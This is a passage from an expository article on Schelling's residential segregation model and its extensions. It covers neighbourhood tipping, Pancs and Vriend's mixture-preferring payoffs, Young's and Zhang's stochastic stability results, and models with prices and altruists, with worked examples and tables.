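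Dokumacı and Sandholm found that, in general, a mixture is stable if few people in it are close to indifferent between staying and leaving. If everyone's limit is 1.1, nobody is exactly at their limit when the ratio is one to one, so a small disturbance doesn't change anyone's decision. Under the other schedule, some people are always at their limit, and when they move, they push others past theirs.

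### The order in which people leave

The arches rest on the assumption that the people inside the area are always the most tolerant of their type. Dokumacı and Sandholm pointed out that this must be true once the area has settled but need not be before. If some intolerant whites are still inside, they may leave before tolerant ones arrive, and the number of whites can fall at a point where the arch implies that it will rise. Dokumacı and Sandholm therefore rebuilt the model as a game in which people at every level of tolerance gradually switch to their current best response. The new model has the same equilibria, including Schelling's stable mixture of 80 and 80 and his unstable one of 22 and 34. They also proved that the area always settles. As it does, the number of at least one type only rises or only falls, and the other changes direction at most once.

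### Tipping

Schelling used the model to explain *neighbourhood tipping*, which is said to happen when enough members of a new minority enter an area to make the earlier residents start leaving. Morton Grodzins reported in 1957 that people in some eastern American cities commonly put the tipping point at 20 per cent black, and that once an area began to change from white to black it rarely changed back. Schelling applied the arches to an existing all-white district. The number of houses is fixed, so newcomers can enter only as fast as others move out.

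In a district of 100 houses, all with white owners at the start, suppose black families are ready to buy any house that comes up for sale. The white households have these limits:

| Largest share of blacks accepted | White households with this limit |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 16 |
| 15 per cent | 5 |
| 20 per cent | 60 |
| 50 per cent | 19 |

Ordinary sales bring in ten black families and nothing else happens. The eleventh takes the share past 10 per cent. Even if all eleven sellers came from the 16 least tolerant households, the other five now leave, and the share reaches 16 per cent. The next five won't accept that, and their departure brings it to 21 per cent. Then the 60 households that accept 20 per cent leave, and the last 19 follow. The district tips at 11 per cent, although most of its residents would have accepted almost twice that. Schelling warned that a tipping point need not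 lie at the typical tolerance, and he made the point about the 20 per cent figure in particular in the abstract of his 1969 RAND memorandum.

Reversing the change would take a much larger push than starting it did. Eleven sales were enough to start it because the all-white district was close to its tipping point. But the most tolerant whites accept a district that is up to half black, so black families would have to give up 50 houses before any white household wanted to return. Schelling cautioned that if neighbourhoods rarely change back, tipping may be irreversible, or it may only speed up a change that would have happened anyway.

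#### What sets it off

If Black families have limits too, an all-white district can be stable even when many of them would live there if it were mixed. Enough of them have to move in to make others willing to follow. Schelling listed several ways this could happen: a group might enter together, a few families might move in by mistake, an organisation might introduce them, or someone might redraw the border to include people who had been outside. It can also happen slowly, if families who don't mind being a tiny minority become numerous enough over the years to attract others, who attract still more.

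People may also respond to the racial mix of an area smaller than the whole district. If black families are willing to move into any pocket of 50 houses that is 30 per cent black, 15 black families are enough to start an inflow, though they may make up only 1.5 per cent of a district of 1,000 houses. If the white residents nearby count only their closest neighbours, the change spreads more as it does on the checkerboard.

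Expectations can make a neighbourhood tip earlier. Schelling cited A. J. Mayer's 1960 study of Russell Woods, a district of about 700 family houses. Black families bought a few of the houses in 1955, and the third sale convinced everyone that the district would become mixed. A year later black families had bought 40 houses, and two years after that they made up more than half the residents. People who expect an area to change may leave before the ratio reaches their own limit, and their departure strengthens the expectation. But this happens only if they think they will lose by waiting, for instance because they fear that prices will fall or that they will be unable to sell. Banks and estate agents can add to the effect if they refuse to serve black buyers in all-white districts but start serving them in a district once a few have moved in, because demand from the whole city then concentrates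 there.

A district that starts to tip does not always end up with black families in every house. There may be enough black families to make the white families leave but too few to fill the houses, so the district ends up all black and partly empty. Or the least tolerant white families may leave while the rest will accept a much higher black share. The change then stops, and resumes only if ordinary turnover raises the black share to the limits of those who stayed.

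An area can cross an arch without tipping. An arch marks where one type starts to leave, but the numbers may still return to a mixture. With *r* = 5 and equal groups, an area of 90 whites and 80 blacks lies outside both arches, and people of both types leave, but the area settles at 80 of each. Haw and Hogan defined tipping as a push that carries an area across the boundary between the starting points that lead to one equilibrium and those that lead to another. These boundaries run through the unstable mixtures.

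Schelling devoted a 1972 essay entirely to this model. According to Zhang's *Tipping and Residential Segregation* (2011), the essay's diagrams differ slightly from those of 1971, but the central idea is the same. In both versions, an outside event starts the tipping. Zhang cites the economist Markus Möbius, who argued in 2000 that the model can therefore explain why ghettos persist but not how they form.

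In *Social Interactions, Racial Segregation and The Dynamics of Tipping*, Kollmann, Marsiglio and colleagues (2018) built a simpler model of a white district. Leaving has a net cost *c*, on a scale where households' personal inclinations to leave are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each household's wish to leave also grows by *J* times the share of whites who have already left. If *J* is greater than 1 and *c* lies between 0 and *J* − 1, the tipping point is a share of *c*/(*J* − 1). With a cost of 0.2 and a *J* of 2, those who left return if less than a fifth of the whites have gone, and all the whites leave if more have. Migration can push a district past this point, and a change in the costs and benefits of moving can shift the point. Chance alone can also tip a district with a limited number of households, if enough of them happen to leave at about the same time.

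### Where the leavers go

In Schelling's model, people who leave the neighbourhood go to a place where their own type predominates or where type does not matter. That place never fills up or changes, however many people arrive. Zhang contrasts this with the checkerboard, where everyone who moves stays on the board and the movers create the separated areas. The neighbourhood model has no house prices, although falling prices in a district that whites are leaving might attract buyers of either type. In *Price and Prejudice*, Dorn (2008) considered the absence of prices and expectations a key limitation.

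Schelling briefly considered what happens if there is only one other place to live, so that everyone who leaves one area moves to the other. With *r* = 5 and twice as many whites as blacks, this creates a stable mixture of all the blacks and some of the whites in the preferred area. With *r* = 5 and equal numbers of each, it destroys the mixture of 80 whites and 80 blacks.

Haw and Hogan (2019), in *A dynamical systems model of unorganised segregation in two neighbourhoods*, analysed the case where both areas are equally attractive and people have the same limits in each. By their formulas, if the two types are equal in number and equally tolerant, a stable mixture needs an *r* above 6, twice the value for a single area. A mixed area could therefore separate after a new border turned the outside world into a second area where type mattered, even if nobody's tolerance changed. Capping the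 number of one type is also riskier with two linked areas, because it produces a lasting mixture only in some cases and can break up an existing one.

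## What happens when everyone prefers a mixed neighbourhood

An obvious objection to Schelling's main results is that the boards may have separated only because no agent minded separation. His agents tolerated mixed neighbourhoods, but under flat utility they were just as happy in wholly separate ones, so once they had drifted apart they had no reason to come back. Schelling did try agents who wanted a mixture, but those trials were few and tentative, and one type always outnumbered the other.

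In *Schelling's Spatial Proximity Model of Segregation Revisited*, Pancs and Vriend (2003) tested whether agents would still segregate if they all strictly preferred a half-and-half neighbourhood, and so were worse off living entirely among their own type.

### Payoffs that reward mixture

An agent's payoff in their model depends on *x*, the percentage of its neighbours who belong to the other type:

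payoff = *a* + *d*(50 − |*x* − 50|) if *x* is at most *c*, and 0 if *x* is higher

Here *c* is the highest percentage of unlike neighbours that the agent tolerates, and *d* sets how much the agent values mixture. If *d* is zero and *c* is 50, the formula gives Schelling's flat utility. If *d* is positive, the payoff peaks at *x* = 50 and falls as either type comes to dominate.

Pancs and Vriend compared two peaked payoffs. The *asymmetric* one has *c* = 50, so the payoff drops to zero as soon as an agent is outnumbered. The *symmetric* one has *c* = 100, so being outnumbered three to one is as good as outnumbering others three to one. They also tried a *spiked* payoff, which is positive at exactly half and half and zero everywhere else. The table gives an example of each for an agent with eight neighbours. The sizes of the payoffs are arbitrary, since only an agent's ranking of neighbourhoods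 affects its choices.

| Like neighbours out of eight | Flat | Asymmetric peaked | Symmetric peaked | Spiked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The rules of movement are simpler than Schelling's. At each turn a computer picks one agent at random. The agent compares its present place with every vacant one, however far away, and takes the best. If several are equally good, it chooses among them at random, so even a satisfied agent may move. Game theorists call this process *best-response dynamics*.

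The model can settle only in a Nash equilibrium, an arrangement in which no agent would gain by moving. Pancs and Vriend call these equilibria *myopic* because their agents, like Schelling's, do not look ahead. An equilibrium is strict if every agent would lose by moving, and weak if some agent has an equally good place to go. A weak equilibrium can break down, because that agent may move and give another agent a reason to move.

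### A board of 25 squares

Pancs and Vriend began with a five-by-five board, which is small enough that every equilibrium can be listed. It has ten agents of each type and five vacant squares, which gives about 4.9 billion possible arrangements if two that differ only by swapping the types count as one.

They measured separation mainly by counting clusters. Agents of one type belong to the same cluster if they are linked side to side, or across vacant squares that touch only their own type. Two clusters, one for each type, mean complete separation. The working paper has these figures for the equilibria and for 1,000 runs of 100,000 turns under each payoff:

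| | Random scatter | Flat | Asymmetric peaked | Symmetric peaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of equilibria | | 430,110 | 2,880 | 387,954 |
| Average clusters in an equilibrium | | 4.3 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| Average clusters at the end of a run | 7.8 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Average share of like neighbours at the end | 47% | 80% | 73% | 50% |
| Agents (of 20) with no unlike neighbour at the end | 1.1 | 10.5 | 8.8 | 0.1 |
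| Runs (of 1,000) that ended in an equilibrium | | 404 | 370 | 999 |

Under the asymmetric payoff, people who want mixture have fewer mixed equilibria than people who don't care. All 2,880 equilibria under this payoff are also equilibria under flat utility, but most of the flat-utility equilibria disappear, because an agent living mostly among its own type now has a reason to leave whenever a half-and-half place is vacant. Of those that remain, 64 per cent are completely separated.

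The agents separate more than the list of equilibria suggests. Many equilibria under flat utility are fairly mixed, yet 91 per cent of the runs ended in complete separation, as did 98 per cent under the asymmetric payoff.

Most of these separated boards were not in equilibrium when the run stopped, because agents kept moving between equally good places. These moves took the board in and out of equilibrium without mixing the groups. When Pancs and Vriend had agents move only if they could do strictly better, every run under both payoffs ended in an equilibrium, and the boards were about as separated as before.

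The agents still found equilibria far more often than chance would predict. Under the asymmetric payoff, only about one arrangement in 1.7 million is an equilibrium, but 37 per cent of runs ended in one. Each move fills an attractive vacancy, which leaves the others less reason to move. Equilibria also tend to lie close together, since moving an indifferent agent often turns one equilibrium into another.

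The symmetric payoff gave a different result, with five clusters on average at the end of a run. Pancs and Vriend counted this as more segregation than in a random scatter, which has 7.8 clusters. By two other measures, though, the final boards were at least as mixed as chance would make them. The average agent had as many like neighbours as unlike ones, and almost no agent lacked a neighbour of the other type, compared with about one in 20 in a random scatter. A few clusters can still leave everyone with mixed neighbours if the clusters are long and thin, like the lines that formed when Schelling's own agents wanted a mixture.

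The contrast was sharper on a board of 100 by 100 squares with 4,000 agents of each type. Pancs and Vriend ran each payoff once for 50 million turns from the same random start, which had just over 2,000 clusters. Flat utility left about four clusters and the asymmetric payoff about 12, while the symmetric payoff left about 1,700 on a board that looked much like a random one. The border between the two territories was fairly straight under flat utility. Under the asymmetric payoff the two types still separated, but the border was winding because agents who prefer a mixed neighbourhood crowd towards it and lengthen it.

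These differences between payoffs also persisted when the rules changed. Pancs and Vriend let everyone move at once, and joined opposite edges of the board so that no square was on an edge. On the small board with joined edges, the asymmetric payoff has only 210 equilibria, and four runs in 1,000 ended in one. The average run still finished with about two clusters.

### The fear of being outnumbered

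Flat utility can segregate a board in two ways. First, agents choose at random among acceptable vacancies, most of which have a majority of their own type, so they drift away from mixed places. Second, agents who must choose between being in a large majority and a small minority always choose the majority. The asymmetric peaked payoff removes the drift but keeps the preference for the majority, and the board still separates. The symmetric payoff removes both the drift and the preference, and the board stays mixed. Pancs and Vriend concluded that segregation on a board is driven by agents preferring an area dominated by their own type to one dominated by the other.

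Suppose an agent with the asymmetric payoff has four like and four unlike neighbours, the mix that gives it the highest payoff. If one like neighbour moves away, only three of the remaining seven are like it, and its payoff falls to zero. It would prefer another evenly mixed place, but other agents want those too and soon fill them. Most of the remaining vacancies are either in places where it would be outnumbered and still get zero, or among its own type, where it would get a positive payoff. It moves to one among its own type, and its departure can cause others to move.

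With the symmetric payoff, the same agent loses very little when its neighbour leaves, since three out of seven is almost as good as half. If it does move, it favours neither type.

The separation on Schelling's original boards is less paradoxical than it first appears, because his payoff was lopsided. Grauwin, Goffette-Nagot and Jensen (2012) remarked in *Dynamic models of residential segregation* that such a payoff could hardly lead to a mixed city. They analysed a city divided into blocks, where everyone in a block has the same neighbours and people occasionally make moves that leave them worse off. They proved that an asymmetric peaked payoff leads to perfectly separated blocks there too. Of the payoffs they examined, this one also left the city furthest below the best achievable total payoff.

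### The ring, where even symmetric preferences divide people

Pancs and Vriend also took Schelling's row, where a mover squeezes in between two others, and joined its ends to make a ring, so that everyone has four neighbours on each side. On a ring with ten agents of each type there are 92,378 possible arrangements. Flat utility has 28 equilibria, and the peaked and spiked payoffs all share the same 18. Two of these 18 appear below, with a completely separated ring for comparison:

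```
equilibrium            +++++00000+++++00000
equilibrium            +0+0+0+0+0+0+0+0+0+0
complete separation    ++++++++++0000000000
```

On the board, the equilibria for agents with the asymmetric payoff were mostly separated. On the ring, when everyone prefers a mixed neighbourhood, all 18 equilibria are perfectly mixed, with every agent having exactly four like and four unlike neighbours. Yet in all 1,000 runs under each payoff, including the symmetric and the spiked, the agents ended up completely separated.

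Complete separation is not an equilibrium under the peaked payoffs. Only four of the 20 agents, those on either side of the two borders, have a half-and-half neighbourhood. Every other agent prefers a border and moves to one when its turn comes. A plus arriving at a border joins the end of the row of pluses and pushes the previous end plus one place inwards, where it has five like neighbours and three unlike. That agent will later return to a border and displace another. Agents move at almost every turn, nearly always to a place they like better, but the two blocks only shift around the ring.

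#### Why the mixed equilibria do not hold

Pancs and Vriend proved that this happens on a ring of any size, provided that the two types are equal in number and each type has more members than an agent has neighbours on one side. They first showed that a perfectly mixed place always exists. Groups of eight consecutive agents contain four pluses on average, because half the agents are pluses. Shifting the group by one place changes the count by at most one, so some group must have exactly four. A newcomer who squeezes into the middle of that group would have an evenly mixed neighbourhood. A similar argument works after the mover has left its old place.

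In an equilibrium, everyone must already have a perfectly mixed neighbourhood, because anyone without one would move to get it. But an agent choosing where to live always has at least two places that offer one, its own and another. Every equilibrium is therefore weak, and random choices between equally good places eventually break it up.

Separation, by contrast, reinforces itself once it has started. Suppose four pluses in a row stand next to four zeros. An agent of either type that settles between them has a perfectly mixed neighbourhood. A plus lengthens the row of pluses and a zero lengthens the row of zeros, so each arrival makes the border and the blocks beside it more stable. Pancs and Vriend showed that from any starting arrangement, some sequence of best responses produces such a border and then complete separation, which no further best response can undo. Given enough random turns,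 the agents will eventually follow such a sequence.

Reluctance to move made almost no difference, even though contented agents would then stay put. Only three of 1,000 runs stopped at a mixed equilibrium, and the other 997 ended in complete separation.

A preference for one's own type is decisive on the board but has no effect on the ring. The symmetric and asymmetric payoffs give the same result there, and so would a payoff that ranked every minority position above every majority position, as long as it ranked an even mixture first.

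#### How long it takes

Eventual separation can take a very long time. On a ring with 100 agents of each type, flat utility gives about 6 × 10²² equilibria, and the peaked payoffs still give 18 equilibria. In two runs that started from the same ring of 110 clusters, agents with flat utility separated completely within 25,000 turns. Agents with a peaked payoff were down to 14 clusters in fewer than 5,000 turns (about 25 per agent), but six clusters remained after 50 million turns.

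The ring sometimes became mixed again suddenly. After almost 100,000 turns with only 12 clusters, the number jumped to 75 and later reached 100, close to what a random ring would have, before it fell again. This begins when a cluster shrinks by chance to exactly four agents. An agent of the other type can then settle in the middle, with two unlike neighbours on each side and two like ones beyond them. This creates new evenly mixed places, and agents from all over the ring move into them. Under flat utility, agents inside a large cluster are already as happy as they can be, so few of them move to such places.

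*Is Segregation Robust?* (Bøg, 2007) studied a one-dimensional version in which people sometimes make mistakes. In its simulations, people also did not separate fully within a reasonable time. For people who move only a few times in their lives, the early fall from 110 clusters to 14 is probably more relevant than the eventual fall to two.

#### Squeezing in or filling a vacancy

On the board, a newcomer needs a vacant square, and agents soon use up the evenly mixed ones. But on the ring, a newcomer makes its own place, so an evenly mixed place is always available, though taking it leaves someone else without one. To check that the number of dimensions did not explain the different results, Pancs and Vriend bent a strip of 25 fixed squares into a ring, with ten agents of each type and five vacancies. As on the board, the agents separated under the flat and asymmetric payoffs but not under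 the symmetric one.

The board is a better model of most housing than the ring, because a family usually needs an empty home to move into. On the ring, a newcomer squeezes in between two neighbours and pushes others along, like a guest pulling up a chair at a round table. A result that depends on this is therefore weaker evidence about cities than a result from the board, though it is striking as game theory.

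### Teaching tolerance and rewarding moves

In *Segregation in networks*, Fagiolo, Valente and Vriend (2007) wrote that integration policy in countries such as Britain and the Netherlands had relied on promoting openness and tolerance, in the hope that mixed neighbourhoods would follow. By the mid-2000s many people there thought the policy had failed.

Pancs and Vriend's results suggest that such a policy could change people's minds and still leave a city segregated. Suppose a campaign persuades everyone who was indifferent to separation to prefer an even mixture, but leaves them as unwilling as before to be outnumbered. On the five-by-five board, this change from the flat to the asymmetric payoff lowers the average share of like neighbours only from 80 to 73 per cent. It also makes people less content, because nearly everyone in a divided city is satisfied under the flat payoff, whereas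 people who prefer an even mixture would rather live in a mixed one.

The board results also suggest that segregation might be avoided if people minded being in the majority as much as being in the minority, since boards with such agents stayed mixed. A liking for mixture was not enough by itself to prevent segregation. In the 2003 abstract, best-response play "will lead to segregation" even if everyone strictly prefers perfect integration. The journal version, *Schelling's Spatial Proximity Model of Segregation Revisited* (Pancs and Vriend, 2007), changed "will" to "may" and added that the results raise some doubts about promoting integration through tolerance. "May" fits the board results better, since agents with the symmetric payoff did not separate.

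The working paper also warned that a simple system of rewards for integrating moves, or taxes on segregating ones, would not work. Nearly every move on a separated ring takes someone to a perfectly mixed place, so the government would pay for almost all of them while the blocks stayed as they were.

The case is less clear on the board. If the government paid people for as long as they lived in a minority, and paid enough to make up for their dislike of it, the asymmetric payoff would in effect become the symmetric one, under which boards stay mixed. *Schelling's model revisited* (2009) gives some support to such payments. In its simulation, households bid against each other for land and separate even when they prefer integrated neighbourhoods. Subsidies to minorities, payments from neighbourhood associations and random assignment of homes all increased mixing. They also raised the total amount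 households were willing to pay for land, a sign that people valued the mixed arrangement more.

None of these models includes landlords who refuse tenants, racist neighbours or differences in income. Fagiolo, Valente and Vriend wrote that institutions and racism may still hinder integration, but that removing such obstacles might not be enough. Most of the models also assume two types of equal size, and unequal numbers can make it impossible for everyone to have an evenly mixed neighbourhood. On the ring, a peaked payoff has no equilibrium unless the types are equal in number. Finding out whether people in actual cities have preferences like the asymmetric payoff requires surveys.

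Changing what agents want does not stop their moves from affecting other people. In *Giant catalytic effect of altruists in Schelling's segregation model*, Jensen, Matreux and colleagues (2018) studied what happens if a few agents take these effects into account. Their model has only one type of agent, and agents care about crowding, so it applies to segregation only by analogy. Each agent is happiest in a block that is half full. There is enough room for everyone to live in such a block, but self-interested agents end up in blocks about 70 per cent full, with an average payoff of 0.59 out of 1.

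Jensen and colleagues then added altruists, who move only if it raises the total payoff of the whole city. Altruists leave crowded blocks because this benefits the many who remain, and they gather in an emptier one. Once enough have gathered, self-interested agents find the block attractive and move in, which relieves the crowding elsewhere. When the block is half full, the altruists leave for another empty one and the process repeats. According to the researchers' formula, in a city of 36 blocks with 40 per cent of its places occupied, altruists making up about 3.5 per cent of the population are enough to bring about the best possible arrangement. The share needed falls as the number of blocks rises. The altruists can do this only because they know how every move affects the whole city and agree on what would be best for it. Jensen and colleagues pointed out that real people disagree about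 what is best.

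## Which patterns last when people sometimes err

Pancs and Vriend's agents never made a move that left them worse off. Real households often do, at least by the standards of these models, because they misjudge a street or take a flat near a new job despite the neighbours. A Nash equilibrium may not last when agents make such moves, and most of these models have many equilibria. In 1990 the game theorists Dean Foster and Peyton Young proposed a stricter test, which lets agents make mistakes and identifies the arrangements that still occur in the long run as mistakes become ever rarer. Game theorists call these arrangements *stochastically stable*.

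### Young's ring

Young applied this test to segregation in his 1998 book *Individual Strategy and Social Structure*. As Bøg describes the model, two types live on a ring, and each resident wants at least one of their two neighbours to be of their own type. Residents move by swapping homes in pairs when this raises the pair's joint welfare. Any ring where everyone has a neighbour of their own type is stable under this rule, whether it has many clusters or only two. Young then added a small chance that a pair swaps even when this does not raise its joint welfare.

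The effect is easy to follow on a ring of 12, where the last place is next to the first:

```
start           +++000+++000
after swap 1    ++000++++000
after swap 2    +000+++++000
after swap 3    000++++++000
```

In the first swap, the plus in third place trades with the zero in sixth. Each still has a like neighbour, so neither gains or loses. The same is true of the second swap, between the second and fifth places, but it leaves the plus in first place isolated. That plus gains by trading with the zero in fourth place, and the ring is then completely separated, after two slips that left the traders no worse off and one ordinary move. The slips could be far apart in time, because everyone was content after the first.

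Splitting the pluses into separate clusters again is harder. To start a new cluster, a plus has to move in among the zeros with no other plus beside it, which leaves it discontented. It will leave at its next opportunity unless a second plus joins it first. Harmless slips can shift the block of six pluses around the ring, but they can't split it.

Suppose a harmless slip happens once in 100 opportunities and a harmful one once in 10,000, so harmful slips are 100 times rarer. If people become more careful and the rates fall to one in 1,000 and one in a million, harmful slips become 1,000 times rarer than harmless ones. As mistakes become rarer still, the ring spends nearly all its time separated, wherever it started.

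In *The Dynamics of Conformity*, Young (2001) gave the residents a strict preference for one neighbour of each type, and the separated rings were still the only stochastically stable ones. Borchert, Burek and colleagues (2015) proved in *An extension of Young's segregation game* that the result also holds with three types.

### Zhang's board

The economist Junfu Zhang took the idea to two dimensions. Zhang (2004), in *Residential segregation in an all-integrationist world*, placed agents of two types on a board with opposite edges joined and no vacant squares. Each agent has 2*n* neighbours, so *n* is four if it counts the eight surrounding squares. An agent with *s* like neighbours has the utility

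*u*(*s*) = *Zs*/*n* if *s* is at most *n*

*u*(*s*) = *Z* − (*Z* − *M*)(*s* − *n*)/*n* if *s* is more than *n*

This is an asymmetric peaked utility. It rises from zero when an agent has no like neighbours to *Z* when exactly half its neighbours are like it, then falls to *M* when all of them are, where *Z* > *M* > 0.

At each turn the computer picks two agents from different neighbourhoods, and they consider swapping homes. If one would gain more than the other would lose, the first pays the second enough to make the swap worthwhile, so only their joint gain matters. Swaps between agents of the same type change nothing.

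#### The joint gain from a swap

Suppose a plus with *s* like neighbours swaps with a zero that has *t* like neighbours. The plus's old house has *s* pluses and 2*n* − *s* zeros around it, so it is worth *u*(*s*) to the plus and *u*(2*n* − *s*) to the zero. If *s* is at most *n*, the difference is

*u*(2*n* − *s*) − *u*(*s*) = [*M* + (*Z* − *M*)*s*/*n*] − *Zs*/*n* = *M*(1 − *s*/*n*)

If *s* is more than *n*, the two formulas change places, and the difference is again *M*(1 − *s*/*n*). By the same reasoning, the other house is worth *M*(1 − *t*/*n*) more to the plus than to the zero. Adding the two gives

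joint gain = *M*(2 − (*s* + *t*)/*n*)

*Z* has dropped out, so how much people like an even mixture doesn't affect any swap. That preference raises the value of a house in a nearly even neighborhood by the same amount for both types, and a swap depends only on how much more a house is worth to the newcomer than to the person leaving it. That difference comes entirely from *M*, the advantage of living among one's own type over living among the other.

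Now count the pairs of neighbours who are of different types, a number Zhang calls *ρ*. Before the swap, the plus has 2*n* − *s* unlike neighbours and the zero has 2*n* − *t*. Afterwards, the zero in the plus's old house has *s* unlike neighbours, and the plus in the zero's old house has *t*. So

fall in *ρ* = 4*n* − 2(*s* + *t*) = (2*n*/*M*) × joint gain

For example, suppose *n* is 4 and both agents have three like neighbours out of eight. After the swap each has five. Their joint gain is *M*(2 − 6/4) = *M*/2, and the number of unlike pairs falls by 16 − 12 = 4. With Zhang's values, *Z* = 1 and *M* = 0.6, each agent's utility rises from 0.75 to 0.9, for a joint gain of 0.3.

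A *potential function* is a single number for the whole arrangement whose changes track the gains of whoever moves. Here it is −*ρ* multiplied by *M*/2*n*. Every swap that benefits the two partners raises this number and so reduces the number of unlike pairs, even though nobody on the board is trying to raise it.

#### Why gains lead towards segregation

A swap raises joint utility only if *s* + *t* is less than 2*n*, that is, if the two agents together have fewer like neighbours than unlike ones. Swaps that would mix the city do not meet this condition. In Zhang's example, a white agent wants to move from a neighbourhood that is 80 per cent white to one that is 60 per cent white. The black agent who lives there would have to move from 40 per cent black to 20 per cent. With *M* at 0.6, the white agent would gain 0.16 and the black agent would lose 0.4, so no price would be acceptable to both.

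If *M* is zero, living entirely among one's own type is as bad as living entirely among the other. Every swap then has a joint gain of zero, so agents have no more reason to make a separating swap than a mixing one. In the long run every arrangement is equally likely, and the board looks like a random scatter. This matches Pancs and Vriend's finding that boards stay mixed under the symmetric payoff, although their agents make no mistakes. If *M* were negative, swaps with a positive joint gain would create unlike pairs.

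### What happens in the long run

Zhang's agents follow the *logit rule*, which economists use to describe choices that they can only partly predict. If the joint gain is *G*, the chance that the two agents swap is

1/(1 + e^(−*βG*))

Here e is about 2.718, and *β* measures how closely people follow their preferences about neighbours. If *β* is zero, every possible swap has an even chance of happening. If it is very large, people almost always make swaps that benefit them and almost never make those that don't. Zhang derives the rule by adding a random term to each agent's utility. The term can stand for bad judgement or for things the model leaves out, such as the distance to work. In the second case, a "mistake" may be a sensible move.

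The table shows how the rule works with *n* = 4, *M* = 0.6 and *β* = 10, the values in Zhang's simulations, if two agents of different types live in similar surroundings:

| Like neighbours of each agent (of eight) | Joint gain | Chance that they swap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 | 95% |
| 4 | 0 | 50% |
| 5 | −0.3 | 5% |
| 8 | −1.2 | 0.0006% |

"In the long run" has an exact meaning here. Whatever the starting arrangement, the share of time that the board spends in each arrangement settles down to a fixed value. To find these values, take two arrangements *x* and *y* that differ by one swap. The computer is equally likely to pick the two agents in either arrangement. By the logit rule, if the swap from *x* to *y* has the joint gain *G*, it is e^(*βG*) times as likely to happen as the reverse swap. If the board spends e^(*βG*) times as long in *y* as in *x*, it therefore passes from *x* to *y*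 exactly as often as from *y* to *x*. Only one set of shares balances every such pair of arrangements, because swaps can lead from any arrangement to any other. Since *G* is proportional to the fall in unlike pairs, it follows that

(time in *x*)/(time in *y*) = e^(*β*(*M*/2*n*)(*ρ*(*y*) − *ρ*(*x*)))

With the values in the table, an arrangement is about 2.1 times as common as one with one more unlike pair. As *β* grows, the model is nearly always in the arrangements with the fewest unlike pairs, which are the completely separated ones. These are the stochastically stable arrangements. Young had already proved more generally that in any game with a potential function, agents who follow this rule nearly always end up where the potential is highest.

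The formula compares individual arrangements, and there are vastly more mixed arrangements than separated ones. If people err often, the board can therefore look mixed most of the time, even though each separated arrangement is more common than each mixed one. This is why the theorem requires a large *β*. In Zhang's simulations on a 100-by-100 board, the board never reached Zhang's threshold for separation when *β* was below 2. It always did so fairly quickly when *β* was 4, and raising *β* above 40 made little difference.

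Separation also requires agents to care about a local neighbourhood. If everyone counted the whole city as their neighbourhood, no swap would change anybody's mixture, and all arrangements would be equally common. Increasing a small neighbourhood from four neighbours to eight, however, cut the time boards took to separate by more than half, because agents with only four neighbours differ less from one another and so take longer to find a partner for a worthwhile swap.

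### Tipping from one city pattern to another

Schelling's neighbourhood needed an outside event to tip it. In Zhang's 2011 extension of the board model, people's mistakes start the tipping, and the pattern of the whole city tips.

Each equilibrium has a *basin of attraction*, the set of arrangements from which the board can reach that equilibrium without anyone making a losing swap. After one or two mistakes the board is usually still inside the basin and soon returns. If enough mistakes accumulate before anyone corrects them, the board crosses into another basin, and beneficial swaps then lead it to a different equilibrium. Zhang calls this crossing *tipping* and a point on the boundary a *tipping point*. To leave a basin, the board must reach a higher number of unlike pairs, and a separated city has further to go because it starts with the fewest. Zhang measures an equilibrium's resistance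 to tipping by how soon the board returns to it on average, and proves that completely separated patterns are the most resistant.

In one simulation, 900 households lived in stripes two rows deep, so that a typical household had five like neighbours out of eight. This pattern is an equilibrium, with 1,260 unlike pairs. It lasted for a while because only about one in 20 of the proposed swaps between the types went ahead. Then several mistakes close together raised the number of unlike pairs to 1,359, and many households could now gain by swapping. The number fell steeply, and after about 28,000 turns, or some 60 chances to move per household, the board was highly segregated.

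Another simulation started from a checkerboard, where everyone has four like neighbours and the highest possible utility. The pattern broke down at once. When a black and a white household consider swapping houses, each would find another even mixture and lose no utility, so under the logit rule they swap half the time. The swap leaves their neighbours worse off. Around the house that passed from a black household to a white one, four black households now have three like neighbours and four white households have five. The same happens, with the types exchanged, around the other house. In total, the 16 neighbours lose 2.8 units of utility.

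Some of these neighbours are now in the same position as the households in the worked example above. A black household with three like neighbours can swap with a white household that also has three, and each gains 0.15. The swap removes four unlike pairs and makes more of their neighbours want to move. To restore the checkerboard, many households would have to make losing swaps one after another.

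Once the city has separated, most households have no evenly mixed place to move to. A black household in an all-black area can swap with another black household, which changes nothing, or with a white household in an all-white area, which would leave both surrounded by the other type. When that second kind of swap comes up, the chance that the two households make it is about 1 in 160,000. Along the border, where households have some neighbours of each type, mistakes are common but easily reversed.

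### When segregation is good for the people in the model

On Zhang's board of 900 households, total utility is 900 in the checkerboard. In two solid bands, the 120 households along the borders get 0.9 each and the other 780 get 0.6, for a total of 576. The city therefore settles into a pattern that is much worse for its residents than the checkerboard, although most swaps along the way benefited the two households that made them. Zhang describes this as a coordination failure, like Ruth and Karl sitting at the wall table.

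A different model by the same author gives the opposite verdict. Zhang (2004), in *A Dynamic Model of Residential Segregation*, included vacant homes and house prices. A home costs more if more of the homes around it have occupants, and after some rescaling its price is simply the number of neighbours. Black households care only about the price. White households also get a benefit *p* from each white neighbour. If *Y* is income and a home has *W* white and *B* black neighbours, the utilities are

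black household: *Y* − (*W* + *B*)

white household: *Y* + *pW* − (*W* + *B*)

The households' tastes are linear, so each additional neighbour of a given type always adds or subtracts the same amount of satisfaction. Households may move to a vacant home or swap homes with each other.

Let *p* be 2, and suppose a white household moves from a place with three white and three black neighbours to one with five white and one black. It pays a price of 6 at both addresses and gains 4 from its two extra white neighbours. At the old address, three white households each lose 1 and three black households each gain 1 from the lower price, so their gains and losses cancel out. At the new address, five white households each gain 1 and one black household loses 1. The other households together gain 4, the same as the mover.

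Each of two white neighbours adds *p* − 1 to the other's utility, and in any other pair each neighbour lowers the other's utility by 1. Whatever a mover gains from its neighbours, they therefore gain from it, so every move changes total utility by twice the mover's gain, and half of total utility serves as the potential function. The pattern that lasts is the one that maximizes total utility, and if there are few enough vacancies, white households cluster in it. White households pay more for their homes, and most of the vacant homes are in black areas. Even a slight preference among whites produces this, although blacks don't care who their neighbours are.

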